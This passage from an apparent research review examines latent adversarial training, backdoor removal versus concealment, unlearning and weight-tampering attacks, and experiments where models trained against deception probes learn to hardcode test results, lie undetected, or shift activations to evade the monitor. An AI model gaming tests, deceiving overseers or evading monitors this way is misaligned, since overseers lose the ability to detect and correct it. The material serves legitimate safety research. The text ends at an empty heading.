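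The success rates depend heavily on the grader. After reading the replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes their grader counted were false positives. With a second grader that counted replies as successes more readily, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0%, compared with 8.9% in the table. The training methods ranked similarly under both graders. The researchers found the trained model difficult to jailbreak by hand, but a question framed as a history lesson worked.

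Assogba and colleagues tested LAT on four other models in 2026, as a baseline for their own defence. They applied twelve jailbreaks and computed a safety score, which is 100 when no reply contains anything harmful. Their utility score averages the model's MMLU score, its score on an instruction-following test, and the fluency of its replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after LAT | Utility before | Utility after LAT | MMLU before | MMLU after LAT |
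|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 72.7 |

LAT made all four models safer, but the safest two were also the most damaged. Some of their safety may come from that damage, since a garbled reply contains nothing harmful. Qwen, trained with the same settings, kept almost all of its abilities and gained the least safety.

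The results also show that MMLU scores can miss serious damage from LAT. Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.1 to 25.7. Sheshadri and colleagues checked conversation quality and compliance for their jailbreak-resistant models and found little damage. For the backdoor models, they measured general knowledge only with MMLU and used the reward model to judge the quality of ordinary replies.

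### Hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is a harder test of removal than refusal, because the model should no longer have the knowledge at all. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried a harmless case, making a model forget the Harry Potter books. An existing method trains the model on versions of the books with generic terms in place of distinctive ones. The researchers extended this method to also train the model away from the original text, then added LAT.

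The experiment measured how familiar the model still was with the books, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2 started at 0.533. The extended method brought it down to 0.042 and LAT to 0.027. LAT helped most when the prompt contained summaries of the books, where familiarity fell from 0.116 to 0.039. MMLU fell by a further 1.7 points.

The more serious experiments used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The model was Zephyr-7B, and the researchers added LAT to two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the hazardous text less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead changes the activations at one layer, by minimizing

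average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖h_new − h_original‖² over ordinary tokens

where h_new and h_original are the activations of the model in training and of a frozen copy, and u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout. The first term draws the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, c·u, so that later layers receive nothing they can use. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. For Zephyr, c was 6.5 and α was 1,200. When LAT is added, the adversary perturbs the activations just before this layer so as to make the hazardous text more likely, and training has to misdirect them anyway.

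After training the model, Sheshadri and colleagues tested how easily it relearned the hazardous knowledge. They trained it on two randomly chosen hazardous documents up to 20 times and recorded its best score. All figures are percentages.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – | – |
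| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent and LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU and LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 43.0 | 31.0 |

Before relearning, LAT lowered the scores in every case, and with RMU it lowered them to chance. It also made gradient ascent much less harmful to general knowledge. Training used documents and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the effect carried over to a different kind of task.

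Two documents cannot contain the answers to a thousand-question test, so most of what the models regained must still have been in their weights. This is compatible with RMU's loss, which changes one layer's output but does not require the weights to lose any information.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that relearning from two documents closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. They conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But the models trained with LAT started with lower scores, so they had a wider gap to close. In the paper's table, relearning raised scores by an average of 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The LAT models scored lower after relearning because they had started lower, not because they regained less.

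### Tampering with the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning more severely in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, saved eight versions of the model from each method, and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

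This time LAT made RMU worse. The original model scored 70% on the biology questions. RMU reduced this to 26%, and RMU with LAT only to 32%. The most effective tampering attack raised the scores to 57% without LAT and 64% with it, gains of 31 and 32 points. This again suggests that LAT had little effect on how much the attack could recover.

Several researchers worked on both this study and the earlier ones, so unfamiliarity with LAT is unlikely to explain the reversal. The experiments differed in the base model, the amount of training text and the settings for RMU. Che and colleagues give one figure per method, without repeated runs, so the six-point difference could partly be chance. Still, the result shows that the benefit Sheshadri and colleagues found on Zephyr is not guaranteed on another model.

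Other methods fared little better under tampering. Within 16 steps, fine-tuning could undo every method that left the model useful. For six of the eight, a single step on 64 biology texts restored more than 25 points. Since those texts were chosen to contain nothing hazardous, this is even stronger evidence that the dangerous knowledge was still there. One method, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, held the score to 36%, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text.

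Testing with prompts alone would have made these methods look much more effective. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 34% for RMU and 39% for RMU with LAT. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt did. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt-based attack that it kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues argue that tests of inputs and outputs can only set a lower bound on the worst a model might do.

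They also attacked nine versions of Llama-3 that other groups had released, including the jailbreak-resistant model of Sheshadri and colleagues. Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to tampering. Casper and colleagues designed LAT for inputs that developers fail to foresee, and explicitly not for an attacker with access to the model's internals, so this result does not mean that LAT failed at its original purpose. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a suppressed ability is still available to them.

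Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences against tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) combines defences and attacks in one toolkit so that different groups can test safeguards in the same way. After each attack, it measures the model's general abilities as well as its harmfulness. Both measures are needed because a model can score as safe only because it has stopped working, as the Llama-3.1 results show.

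### Removal and concealment can produce the same outputs

A backdoored model may stop reacting to its trigger after LAT for several reasons, and a test with the original trigger can't distinguish them. Training may have destroyed the part of the network that recognized the trigger, so a detector for the trigger's internal signal would correctly stay silent. The signal may still be present but ignored by later layers, so the detector would raise an alarm about a model that no longer misbehaves. Or the backdoor may still work but need a stronger signal. If training has also changed how the network encodes that signal, the detector could miss a backdoor that remains dangerous.

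Relearning and tampering tests can rule out complete removal, because knowledge that returns after one training step cannot have been erased. They are less informative when nothing returns, since a different attack might have succeeded, or the training meant to remove the knowledge might have damaged the model so badly that it can't use knowledge it still has. The tests also don't show where in the network the surviving knowledge was, or whether a probe could have read it before the attack restored it.

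Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, but do not yet confirm it. They leave the analysis of mechanisms to later work. Che and colleagues list the difference between weak and robust suppression as an open question, and released 64 of their models so that others could study it. None of these experiments tested whether a probe that worked on a model before LAT still worked afterwards.

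## What the objective rewards, compared with a penalty on a probe

The training loss determines how each update changes the model, so it provides evidence that behavioural tests cannot. If a loss rewards a model for keeping a probe from firing, an auditor has reason to distrust that probe afterwards. LAT's loss contains no probe, but training a model to resist an adversary might indirectly keep a probe from firing too.

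### A probe inside the loss

Wehner and Fritz added a probe penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. Their loss is

L_total = L_text + λ · p(h)

L_text is low when the model predicts the training text well. The activation h comes from one layer and is an average over tokens, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's own weights, w, stay fixed. For a logistic probe, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation is

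λ · p(1 − p) · w

Each update therefore tends to shift the activation in the direction opposite to w. The lie-detecting probe in the earlier example had weights (2, −1) and gave the lying activation, (2, 1), a score of 2. The gradient at that activation is about 0.105λ × (2, −1), so the penalty lowers the activation's first number and raises its second, regardless of what the model writes. When the activation reaches (0.8, 1.6), its score is −1, the same as for an honest answer.

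In Wehner and Fritz's experiment the text could not change, because the model was learning to predict toxic comments from an existing dataset. The penalty on a comment could fall only if the model represented that comment differently. The penalty acts directly on the activations because its gradient passes through the probe, so training changes them in ways that lower the probe's score.

### A probe score used as a reward

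In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the standard formula for the gradient of the average reward:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇ log P(y | x)]

Here y is an answer to prompt x, P is the probability that the model gives it, and E is the average over answers. The formula needs only the value of each reward, not its derivative, so the reward can come from a step function or a person. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers pause the model, study its activations for a week and then rate them for scheming. Their ratings would work as a reward even though no gradient could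 pass through the researchers.

A reward that reads the model's own activations is more complicated. The weights determine which answers the model writes, and they also determine which activations accompany each answer. Schulman and colleagues show that in such cases the full gradient has two terms:

E[ R(y, h) · ∇ log P(y | x) + ∇R(y, h) ]

In the second term, the answer stays fixed and the gradient passes through the activations, as with a probe penalty. The reinforcement learning methods commonly used for language models omit this term. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prove in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas* that these methods therefore put no direct pressure on the activations to satisfy the probe. A model that wrote the same lies with less suspicious activations would still earn a higher reward, but the algorithm's update does not point towards that change.

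Indirect pressure remains, because the probe's score affects which answers training reinforces. Suppose a model answers honestly 50% of the time, tells lies that set off the probe 40% of the time, and tells lies that do not set it off 10% of the time. A lie earns 1 point for completing the task, and an alarm subtracts 2, so the reward is 0 for an honest answer, −1 for a detected lie and 1 for an undetected lie. Honest answers and undetected lies both score above the average of −0.3, so training makes both more likely. If training continues long enough, undetected lies replace the other answers because they have the highest reward.

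In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction along these lines to his essay. He had argued that a monitor is safer when the reward can't directly alter the representations the monitor reads. He now concedes that if the monitor happens to miss a deceptive plan, training will still reinforce that plan, and may build it up from partial versions. He still thinks training would not directly create such a plan from nothing. His argument also assumes a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as he believes the brain does. A language model has no such separation, so an update that makes an answer more likely can also change the activations that a probe reads.

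Some designs keep the trained model's activations out of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. They pass the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probes to the copy's activations. The second term in the gradient is then zero, because changing the trained model's activations cannot change the score of a given text. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, so the reward also includes a language model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

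Wehner and Fritz's second method also finishes scoring before training begins. The original model generates five replies to each prompt, and the probe's scores identify the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. Wehner and Fritz speculate that a probe penalty allows direct evasion, whereas preference training gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe uses. The gradients support the claim about evasion but don't clearly support the claim about preference training, because the preference loss contains no term that rewards readable activations. A model could learn which replies to prefer while moving its representation of toxicity away from the features that the probe uses.

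### Where LAT's gradient points

LAT's loss is L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where f and g are the layers before and after the perturbation δ. Its gradient changes the later layers so that the perturbation does less harm to the output. It also reaches the earlier layers, and so the activation itself, through

∂L/∂h

This vector shows how the loss changes with each entry of the activation. It replaces the λp(1 − p)w in the probe penalty.

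LAT therefore pushes directly on activations, as does ordinary fine-tuning, because the loss in both depends on them. LAT differs in computing the gradient of the loss at a perturbed activation, where the bad output is more likely, so a switch that ordinary prompts never turn on can affect the update. In both methods, the gradient follows the directions that the later layers use to produce the output and does not depend on a probe.

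How much this affects a probe depends on how closely its weights line up with those directions. In the earlier worked example, the later layers computed a harmfulness score with weights (3, 4). If training shifts the activation against that direction, by (−0.3, −0.4), the output of a probe with weights (3, 4) drops by 2.5, while the output of a probe with weights (4, −3) doesn't change. Monitors that measure what drives a model's behaviour are usually the most useful, but by this reasoning LAT also affects them the most.

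A probe's score can change without being misleading. When developers use LAT against jailbreaks, they train the model to refuse harmful requests. If the model refuses because it recognizes the harm, training could strengthen that recognition, and a probe for harmful requests might work better afterwards. A probe for the model's readiness to comply should fire less often, because the model is less ready to comply.

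The combination of LAT with RMU that Sheshadri and colleagues used for unlearning is an exception, because RMU's loss applies directly to the activations, though it doesn't push them away from any probe's direction. If RMU succeeded completely, all hazardous passages would have the same activation at the layer where the loss is applied. A probe at that layer could still separate hazardous text from ordinary text, perhaps more easily than before, but it could not tell one hazardous passage from another.

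### Robust or "encrypted"

In his 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn considered whether a model's computations might be "encrypted", meaning that an adversary could not reliably control the model by changing activations far from the output. He thought this unlikely unless the model was actively trying to deceive, because researchers had found recognizable concepts inside many kinds of network. A reader replied that LAT might itself reward encryption, even in a model with no deceptive aims. If the adversary, which Jermyn called the Surgeon, cannot find anything useful to change, its attack fails and the loss is low.

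Jermyn agreed that the training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but he hoped the model would instead become "actually robust" by learning to ignore what the Surgeon plants. Another reader doubted that a model could encrypt itself without knowing and controlling its own activations. That would be an obstacle to a deliberate plan, but gradient descent changes a model's weights whether or not the model knows about them.

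A commenter suggested in a follow-up that a bad circuit would not need real encryption, because it could survive by being slightly too hard for the Surgeon to find. Training would then remove only the deceptive circuits that are easy to identify, and a weaker Surgeon would leave more deceptive circuits in place. Jermyn agreed that this is "definitely a thing that can happen." He thought developers could make the Surgeon almost as powerful as they liked, and that the hard part was leaving the model some way to resist it. The commenter was not convinced that this would hold for a Surgeon of limited size. Jermyn welcomed a suggestion to train the Surgeon alongside the model or give it more computation.

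Something similar has happened in image classifiers. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained against a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by a fixed amount. They showed that a network can succeed at this training in at least two very different ways. It can become robust to all small changes, or its loss can become so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient is a poor guide to the most damaging change.

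They found the second solution in practice. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained Inception v3 network caused it to misclassify 26.6% of images, whereas perturbations computed on an undefended network of another design caused it to misclassify 36.3%. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the reverse pattern, with an error rate of 69.6% on its own perturbations and at most 43.8% on those from other networks. Training had made the attack less able to find damaging perturbations, but the network remained vulnerable to perturbations computed on other networks.

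The networks also learned to weaken the one-step attack even though the training gradient contained no term for doing so. The term was missing because the attack uses the input gradient only to decide whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, and a tiny change to the weights almost never alters those decisions. LAT's updates also lack such a term, because they treat the perturbation as a constant, but this doesn't guarantee that the adversary's search will keep working.

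The failure can be sudden. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks can drop to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while robustness to the one-step attack rises quickly. Starting the attack from a random point can prevent this.

LAT on language models normally uses a multi-step search, which makes this failure less likely. But the number of steps and the perturbation bound don't fully determine the adversary's strength. Assogba and colleagues, for example, run their search at a learning rate of 0.001. Whether the search gets near their bound of 6.0 depends on the optimizer and the size of the gradients. If it falls well short, the model has trained against a weaker adversary than the bound suggests.

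A change that misleads an adversary also doesn't necessarily mislead a probe. For example, sharp curvature in the later layers could make an adversary's search fail while leaving the activations that feed into those layers as easy for a probe to read as before.

### A toy backdoor flag

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one number in a hidden layer acts as a backdoor's flag. It is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The later layers produce the bad behaviour whenever the flag is above 0.5. The training prompts contain no triggers, so the flag is 0 on all of them. An adversary that can change the flag by at most 0.6 can raise it to 0.6, so the attack succeeds.

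The table lists some ways the network could change. The old probe is linear, was fitted before training, and sounds an alarm when the flag is above 0.5.

| Change to the network | Does the attack succeed? | Does the trigger still work? | Can a linear probe read the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the flag and the later layers' response to it | No | No | No, and there is nothing to find |
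| Keep the flag but ignore it | No | No | Yes, but the alarm is now false |
| Raise the threshold to 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Double the flag to 2 and the threshold to 1 | No | Yes | Yes, more easily |
| Shrink the flag to 0.4 and the threshold to 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Only a fresh probe |
| Store the flag as the XOR of two values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Store it as the XOR of two doubled values | No | Yes | No |

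Deleting the part of the network that sets the flag would not stop the attack, because the adversary can raise the flag to 0.6 directly, even if no trigger would. The attack fails only when the later layers stop responding to the flag. Once they do, the LAT objective gives no further reward for deleting the part that sets the flag, since the flag is 0 on every training prompt anyway. Successful LAT could therefore leave a flag that still turns on but has no effect.

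Raising the threshold to 0.7 also defeats the adversary but leaves the backdoor working. A threshold above 1 would disable the backdoor. Real losses usually keep falling a little as the attack gets further from success, so training may keep raising the threshold after the attack first fails. Whether the threshold passes 1 depends on the settings and on when training stops.

Training could double the flag as part of a wider change, even though no training prompt turns it on. If the network doubles all its activations and the later layers halve their response, its ordinary outputs stay the same while a perturbation of fixed size has half the effect. This lowers the loss under attack without raising the loss on ordinary requests. Such a change is easy in most current transformers because they rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it.

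A bound that grows with the activations would close part of this loophole. Jermyn wanted to base the bound on the model's weights, which determine how large its activations can get. In one set of experiments, Casper and colleagues set it to a fixed fraction of the activations' size. If the toy network doubled everything, the bound would rise to 1.2, enough to pass the new threshold of 1. But if only the flag and its threshold doubled, the bound would stay at 0.6, because a flag that is 0 during training adds nothing to the measured size.

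Their other rule rescales the limit by how much each neuron usually varies. By itself, this would stop the adversary from changing a dormant flag, which does not vary at all. They avoided that by setting a minimum perturbation for every neuron. In the toy network, the attack would then succeed only if the minimum was large enough to push the flag past its threshold.

A probe penalty would push the flag in the opposite direction, towards a smaller value, if the training data included the trigger. With the flag at 0.4, the old probe no longer fires, but the backdoor still works if the threshold has fallen to 0.2. The lower threshold also helps LAT's adversary, which now needs to add only a little over 0.2. A fresh probe could still read the flag unless other variation in the activations obscured it.

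The XOR (exclusive or) of two values is on when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the network stores the flag as the XOR of two numbers, u and v, and misbehaves when they differ by more than 0.5. The flag is off at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and on at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe with score w₁u + w₂v + b cannot separate these cases, because the scores for the two "off" points and the scores for the two "on" points have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. If both "off" scores were negative and both "on" scores were positive, the sums would differ.

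With a perturbation of length 0.6, the adversary can raise u and lower v by about 0.42 each, which makes them differ by about 0.85. It can therefore still attack the flag, even though the XOR hides it from a linear probe. A small nonlinear probe could read the flag easily. A linear probe at a later layer might also succeed, because the network must compute whether u and v differ before it can use the result.

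Evading the adversary and evading a probe are thus different goals, but one arrangement can achieve both. If u and v take the values 0 and 2 and the threshold is 1, the largest change the adversary can make, 0.85, is too small to cross the threshold. The trigger still works, and no linear probe can read the flag at that layer. LAT would reward only the larger values, not the XOR, because the larger values alone defeat the adversary.

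### Which solution training finds

Several of these networks could have the same loss, so which one training produces also depends on the model's starting point, which weights can change, and how long training lasts. Gradient descent works in small steps and favours changes that help from the start. A weaker response to the flag, or larger activations, can develop gradually and make the attack a little harder at each step. Converting a single flag into an XOR has no such gradual benefit, because the XOR is no harder to attack, so this form of encryption seems unlikely in a short fine-tuning run. But a real network has thousands of dimensions and may be able to hide information in ways that aren't possible in a two-number example.

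Training can also have effects that no term in the loss rewards. The same weights take part in many computations, so an update that makes the model ignore one switch can alter how it represents something unrelated. Casper and colleagues saw an effect of this general kind when some of their runs strengthened backdoors using only data without triggers. Taufeeque and colleagues observed representation drift in reinforcement learning that used no probe. LAT could likewise make an old probe fail even though its loss does not reward that. We cannot calculate how often this happens from the formula for the loss.

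## Experiments that train on a probe's output

Several groups have included a probe's output in a model's training signal and then measured the effect on both the model and the probe. None used LAT, but their results show how much a monitor can deteriorate when training rewards a model for not triggering it. Some groups also measured how probes performed under training that didn't involve a probe, which is closer to LAT.

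*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) showed that a model can learn to evade an internal monitor if developers explicitly reward it for doing so. Normally, though, developers who train on a probe reward the model for something useful, such as working code, and use the probe to discourage dishonest ways of earning the reward. The results have ranged from honest models with working probes to models that lie in nine out of ten answers without triggering the probe.

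### Evading a probe with words or with activations

A model can get past a probe by changing what it writes to text that would have escaped the probe in the original model too. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) calls this an obfuscated policy, where "policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the way a model chooses its outputs. Alternatively, the model's activations can change so that text which used to set off the probe no longer does.

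Researchers can tell whether a model evades a probe through its wording or through changed activations by running the same text through the original model and the trained one. Suppose a probe gives scores between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above 0.5. If a deceptive answer scores 0.3 in both models, the probe misses it because of its wording. If it scores 0.8 in the original model and 0.3 in the trained one, the activations have changed. The difference, −0.5, is a measure of representation drift.

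Taufeeque and colleagues studied both effects in a coding task that rewards cheating. The model writes a Python function and can see the test that will grade the function. A penalty on long answers means that hardcoding the result gets the highest reward. For instance, if the test checks that a function adds 1, 2 and 3 correctly, the model can write one that always returns 6. The researchers reduced the reward whenever a deception probe fired.

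Some models became honest under this penalty. Others learned obfuscated policies and kept hardcoding. They wrote explanations that presented the shortcut as sound engineering, or put the hardcoded function where the grader would read it and admitted elsewhere in the answer that it was a hack. By the end of training, these answers often had lower probe scores than honest ones. A human reader would have easily caught many of them, so a monitor that reads text could have flagged answers the probe missed.

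The outcome of training depended heavily on the size of the probe penalty and the strength of a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Raising either made honesty more likely. The original model would rarely have written a hardcoded solution or a contorted defence of one, so a strong KL penalty discourages both. With both penalties high enough, all four models in the study were honest and passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat.

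Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found much the same with a lie detector that was used only indirectly in training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and when an executive asks it whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

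They fitted a linear detector to activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 5% of the data. Simulated labellers then used the detector's output to choose between the two replies in each remaining example. The labellers valued a truthful reply at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so a model trained on their preferences does best by lying without being detected.

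With reinforcement learning, the result depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. The trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but in only 8% when it caught 95%. The KL penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time under a weak penalty and almost never lied under a strong one. Under the weakest penalty, every answer followed a single template.

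Preference training with DPO was much safer. With any realistic detector, fewer than 25% of the resulting model's answers were deceptive. DPO uses existing pairs of replies, so the model doesn't learn by trial and error which of its own answers escape the detector. LAT likewise usually trains on completions that the developer supplies, which is a reason to expect less evasion from it, though Cundy and Gleave did not test LAT.

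The experiment did not test whether the trained model's own activations had drifted, because the detector always ran on the original model's activations, even when the trained model was being evaluated. The low scores therefore came entirely from the wording of the lies. The detector could still distinguish many lies from truthful answers. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of its answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

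### Drift in models that no probe helped to train

The most important result in the *Atlas* for LAT is that the AUROC of its general deception probes, which read activations, fell from about 0.99 before training to between 0.38 and 0.66 on models that had learned to hardcode. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated a hardcoded answer as less deceptive than an honest one.

The general probes, which learn from examples of deception in other settings, failed on the coding task even when the researchers refitted them on the trained models. But a new linear probe fitted on examples of hardcoding from the task itself scored a perfect 1.00. The trained models still represented whether an answer was hardcoded, though no longer in the way they represented other kinds of deception.

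The models' stated opinions also changed. The share of their responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the models had come to represent hardcoding as honest behaviour. If so, the old probe was in a sense still working, since its output correctly indicated that the model did not class the answer as deceptive. But a developer who does consider hardcoding deceptive could not rely on the probe to detect it.

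This makes the test with a fresh probe harder to pass than it sounds. An auditor needs labelled examples of the particular behaviour to refit a probe, and so has to know what to look for. Someone searching a model for unknown problems has only the general probe that failed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on hardcoded answers also caused the drift without any probe penalty, and adding the penalty did not make it larger in these experiments. Comparing a LAT-trained model with the original model therefore can't isolate LAT's effect on a probe. The right control is a model trained on the same examples for the same time without the adversary. If refusal training alone lowers a probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.66, and refusal training with LAT lowers it to 0.65, the adversary accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.34 drop.

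Wehner and Fritz included such controls in their toxicity experiments. They used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B less toxic, and chose the preferred replies with a text classifier, one probe or ten probes. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with and without a probe penalty in the loss. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC of three sets of probes on the finished models. Two of these sets are old probes. The researchers used the "training probes" in training where the method required them, and did not use the held-out probes in training.

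| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| The same, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

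The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of prompts. The probes did worst on the model trained with only a text classifier. As in the *Atlas*, a monitor lost accuracy even though training did not use it.

However, the figure of 0.770 is odd, because a fresh probe should do at least as well on the finished model as an old one. The experiment was a single noisy run, so the difference may be due to chance. The fresh probe may also have had too few toxic examples to learn from. The original probes each trained on 500 replies, and a model that is toxic 11% of the time would produce only about 55 toxic replies in 500. Successful LAT would create the same shortage, because a model that seldom misbehaves produces few examples of misbehaviour for an auditor to fit a new probe on. Fitting the probe on text given to the model instead of text it generates would avoid the shortage, but might measure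 something slightly different.

### Whether a penalty adds to the drift

The *Atlas* suggests that a probe penalty applied through the reward changes what a model writes but adds nothing to the drift that ordinary training causes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) dispute this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on programming problems with a loophole. The grader calls a function that runs the tests, and a model that defines its own version of this function can pass without solving the problem. They did not tell the model about the loophole, and at first it almost never used it. Without a monitor, however, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs on the standard problem set.

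The probe read layer 22 of 36. Wong and colleagues had fitted it on general examples of deception, and it caught about half of the cheating answers before training. Each answer it flagged lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. Most runs learned to cheat anyway. Evasion through wording came first, and drift followed once cheating was common. By the end, drift averaged −0.24. It was concentrated at layer 22, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9, while scores at two later layers rose slightly. Wong and colleagues conclude that a penalty in the reward is enough to make a model shift its representations away from a probe.

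A member of the *Atlas* team has suggested instead that training on cheating answers changes how the model classifies cheating, whether or not a probe is involved. The researcher repeated parts of the experiment and found a drift of −0.17 at layer 22 in a model trained without a probe penalty, compared with −0.25 in a model trained with the penalty. About two thirds of the effect appeared without the penalty.

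The researcher then fine-tuned the original model to imitate the cheating answers that had evaded the probe. This step used no monitor or reward, yet the drift was −0.27. On a quiz about whether overriding a test is acceptable, the original model endorsed overriding the test in 6 of 20 answers, the imitating model in 12 and the model trained with the penalty in 14. The choice of layer can also explain where the drift appeared. Wong and colleagues had chosen layer 22 because deception was easiest to read there, so a change in what the model counts as deceptive would show up most clearly at that layer.

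If this is right, the penalty still does damage, but indirectly. It favours sneakier cheating, and learning to write sneaky answers changes the activations more than learning to write blatant ones.

Two of Wong and colleagues' results are hard to fit into this account. In one run, they set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never learned to cheat, so all these alarms were false. Over 400 training steps, the alarms almost disappeared and the drift reached −0.2. They then tested the probe on a stored set of cheating answers from other runs. It had caught 89% of them before training and caught 48% afterwards. This model had not trained on cheating, so a new attitude to cheating cannot explain the drop. The penalty had taught the model to stop setting off false alarms, and in the process the probe lost much of its ability to detect cheating.

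The other result comes from runs that used the probe to screen answers, dropping flagged ones from training without penalizing them. Models in some of these runs still learned to cheat through wording that the probe missed, but their activations did not drift. Their activations should have drifted if training on cheating answers were the whole cause.

Both explanations may be partly right, and the size of each effect probably depends on the task. For an auditor, the run without cheating is more worrying, because nothing in the model's outputs showed that the monitor had deteriorated. But it is a single run, and the fall from 89% to 48% was measured with the old probe at its old threshold. A lower threshold or a new probe might recover much of the loss.

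Such damage could easily be mistaken for success, as results from an earlier, smaller version of this benchmark show. Wong and coworkers trained each model three times, penalizing it with a linear probe fitted on examples of cheating. Cheating almost disappeared, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly. An artificial monitor with 90% accuracy did worse, as the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. In the later study, a probe fitted on cheating from earlier runs also suppressed cheating, but in new runs the activations drifted by −0.32, slightly more than under the general deception probe.

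Prasad and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, computed rewards with probes that read a frozen copy of the model, so training did not reward drift in the trained model's activations. After training Gemma-3-12B for 360 steps, they tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. For each false claim, the model wrote 32 candidate corrections or retractions, and the probes picked the best. The chosen candidates succeeded at essentially the same rate whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy.

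This is good evidence that the probes still ranked the candidates correctly, though it comes from one training run. A ranking test would miss an equal drop in every score, but that drop would matter for a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold. A separate probe for false claims, not used in the reward, was right in 85–88% of its alarms on the trained model and caught 56–61% of the false claims. The paper gives no matching figures for the original model, so these results do not show whether the probe had got worse.

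The training also left the model's ordinary answers largely unchanged. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which improved what it wrote next. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour changed far more easily than its representations, though they say more training might alter this.

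### What predicts the damage

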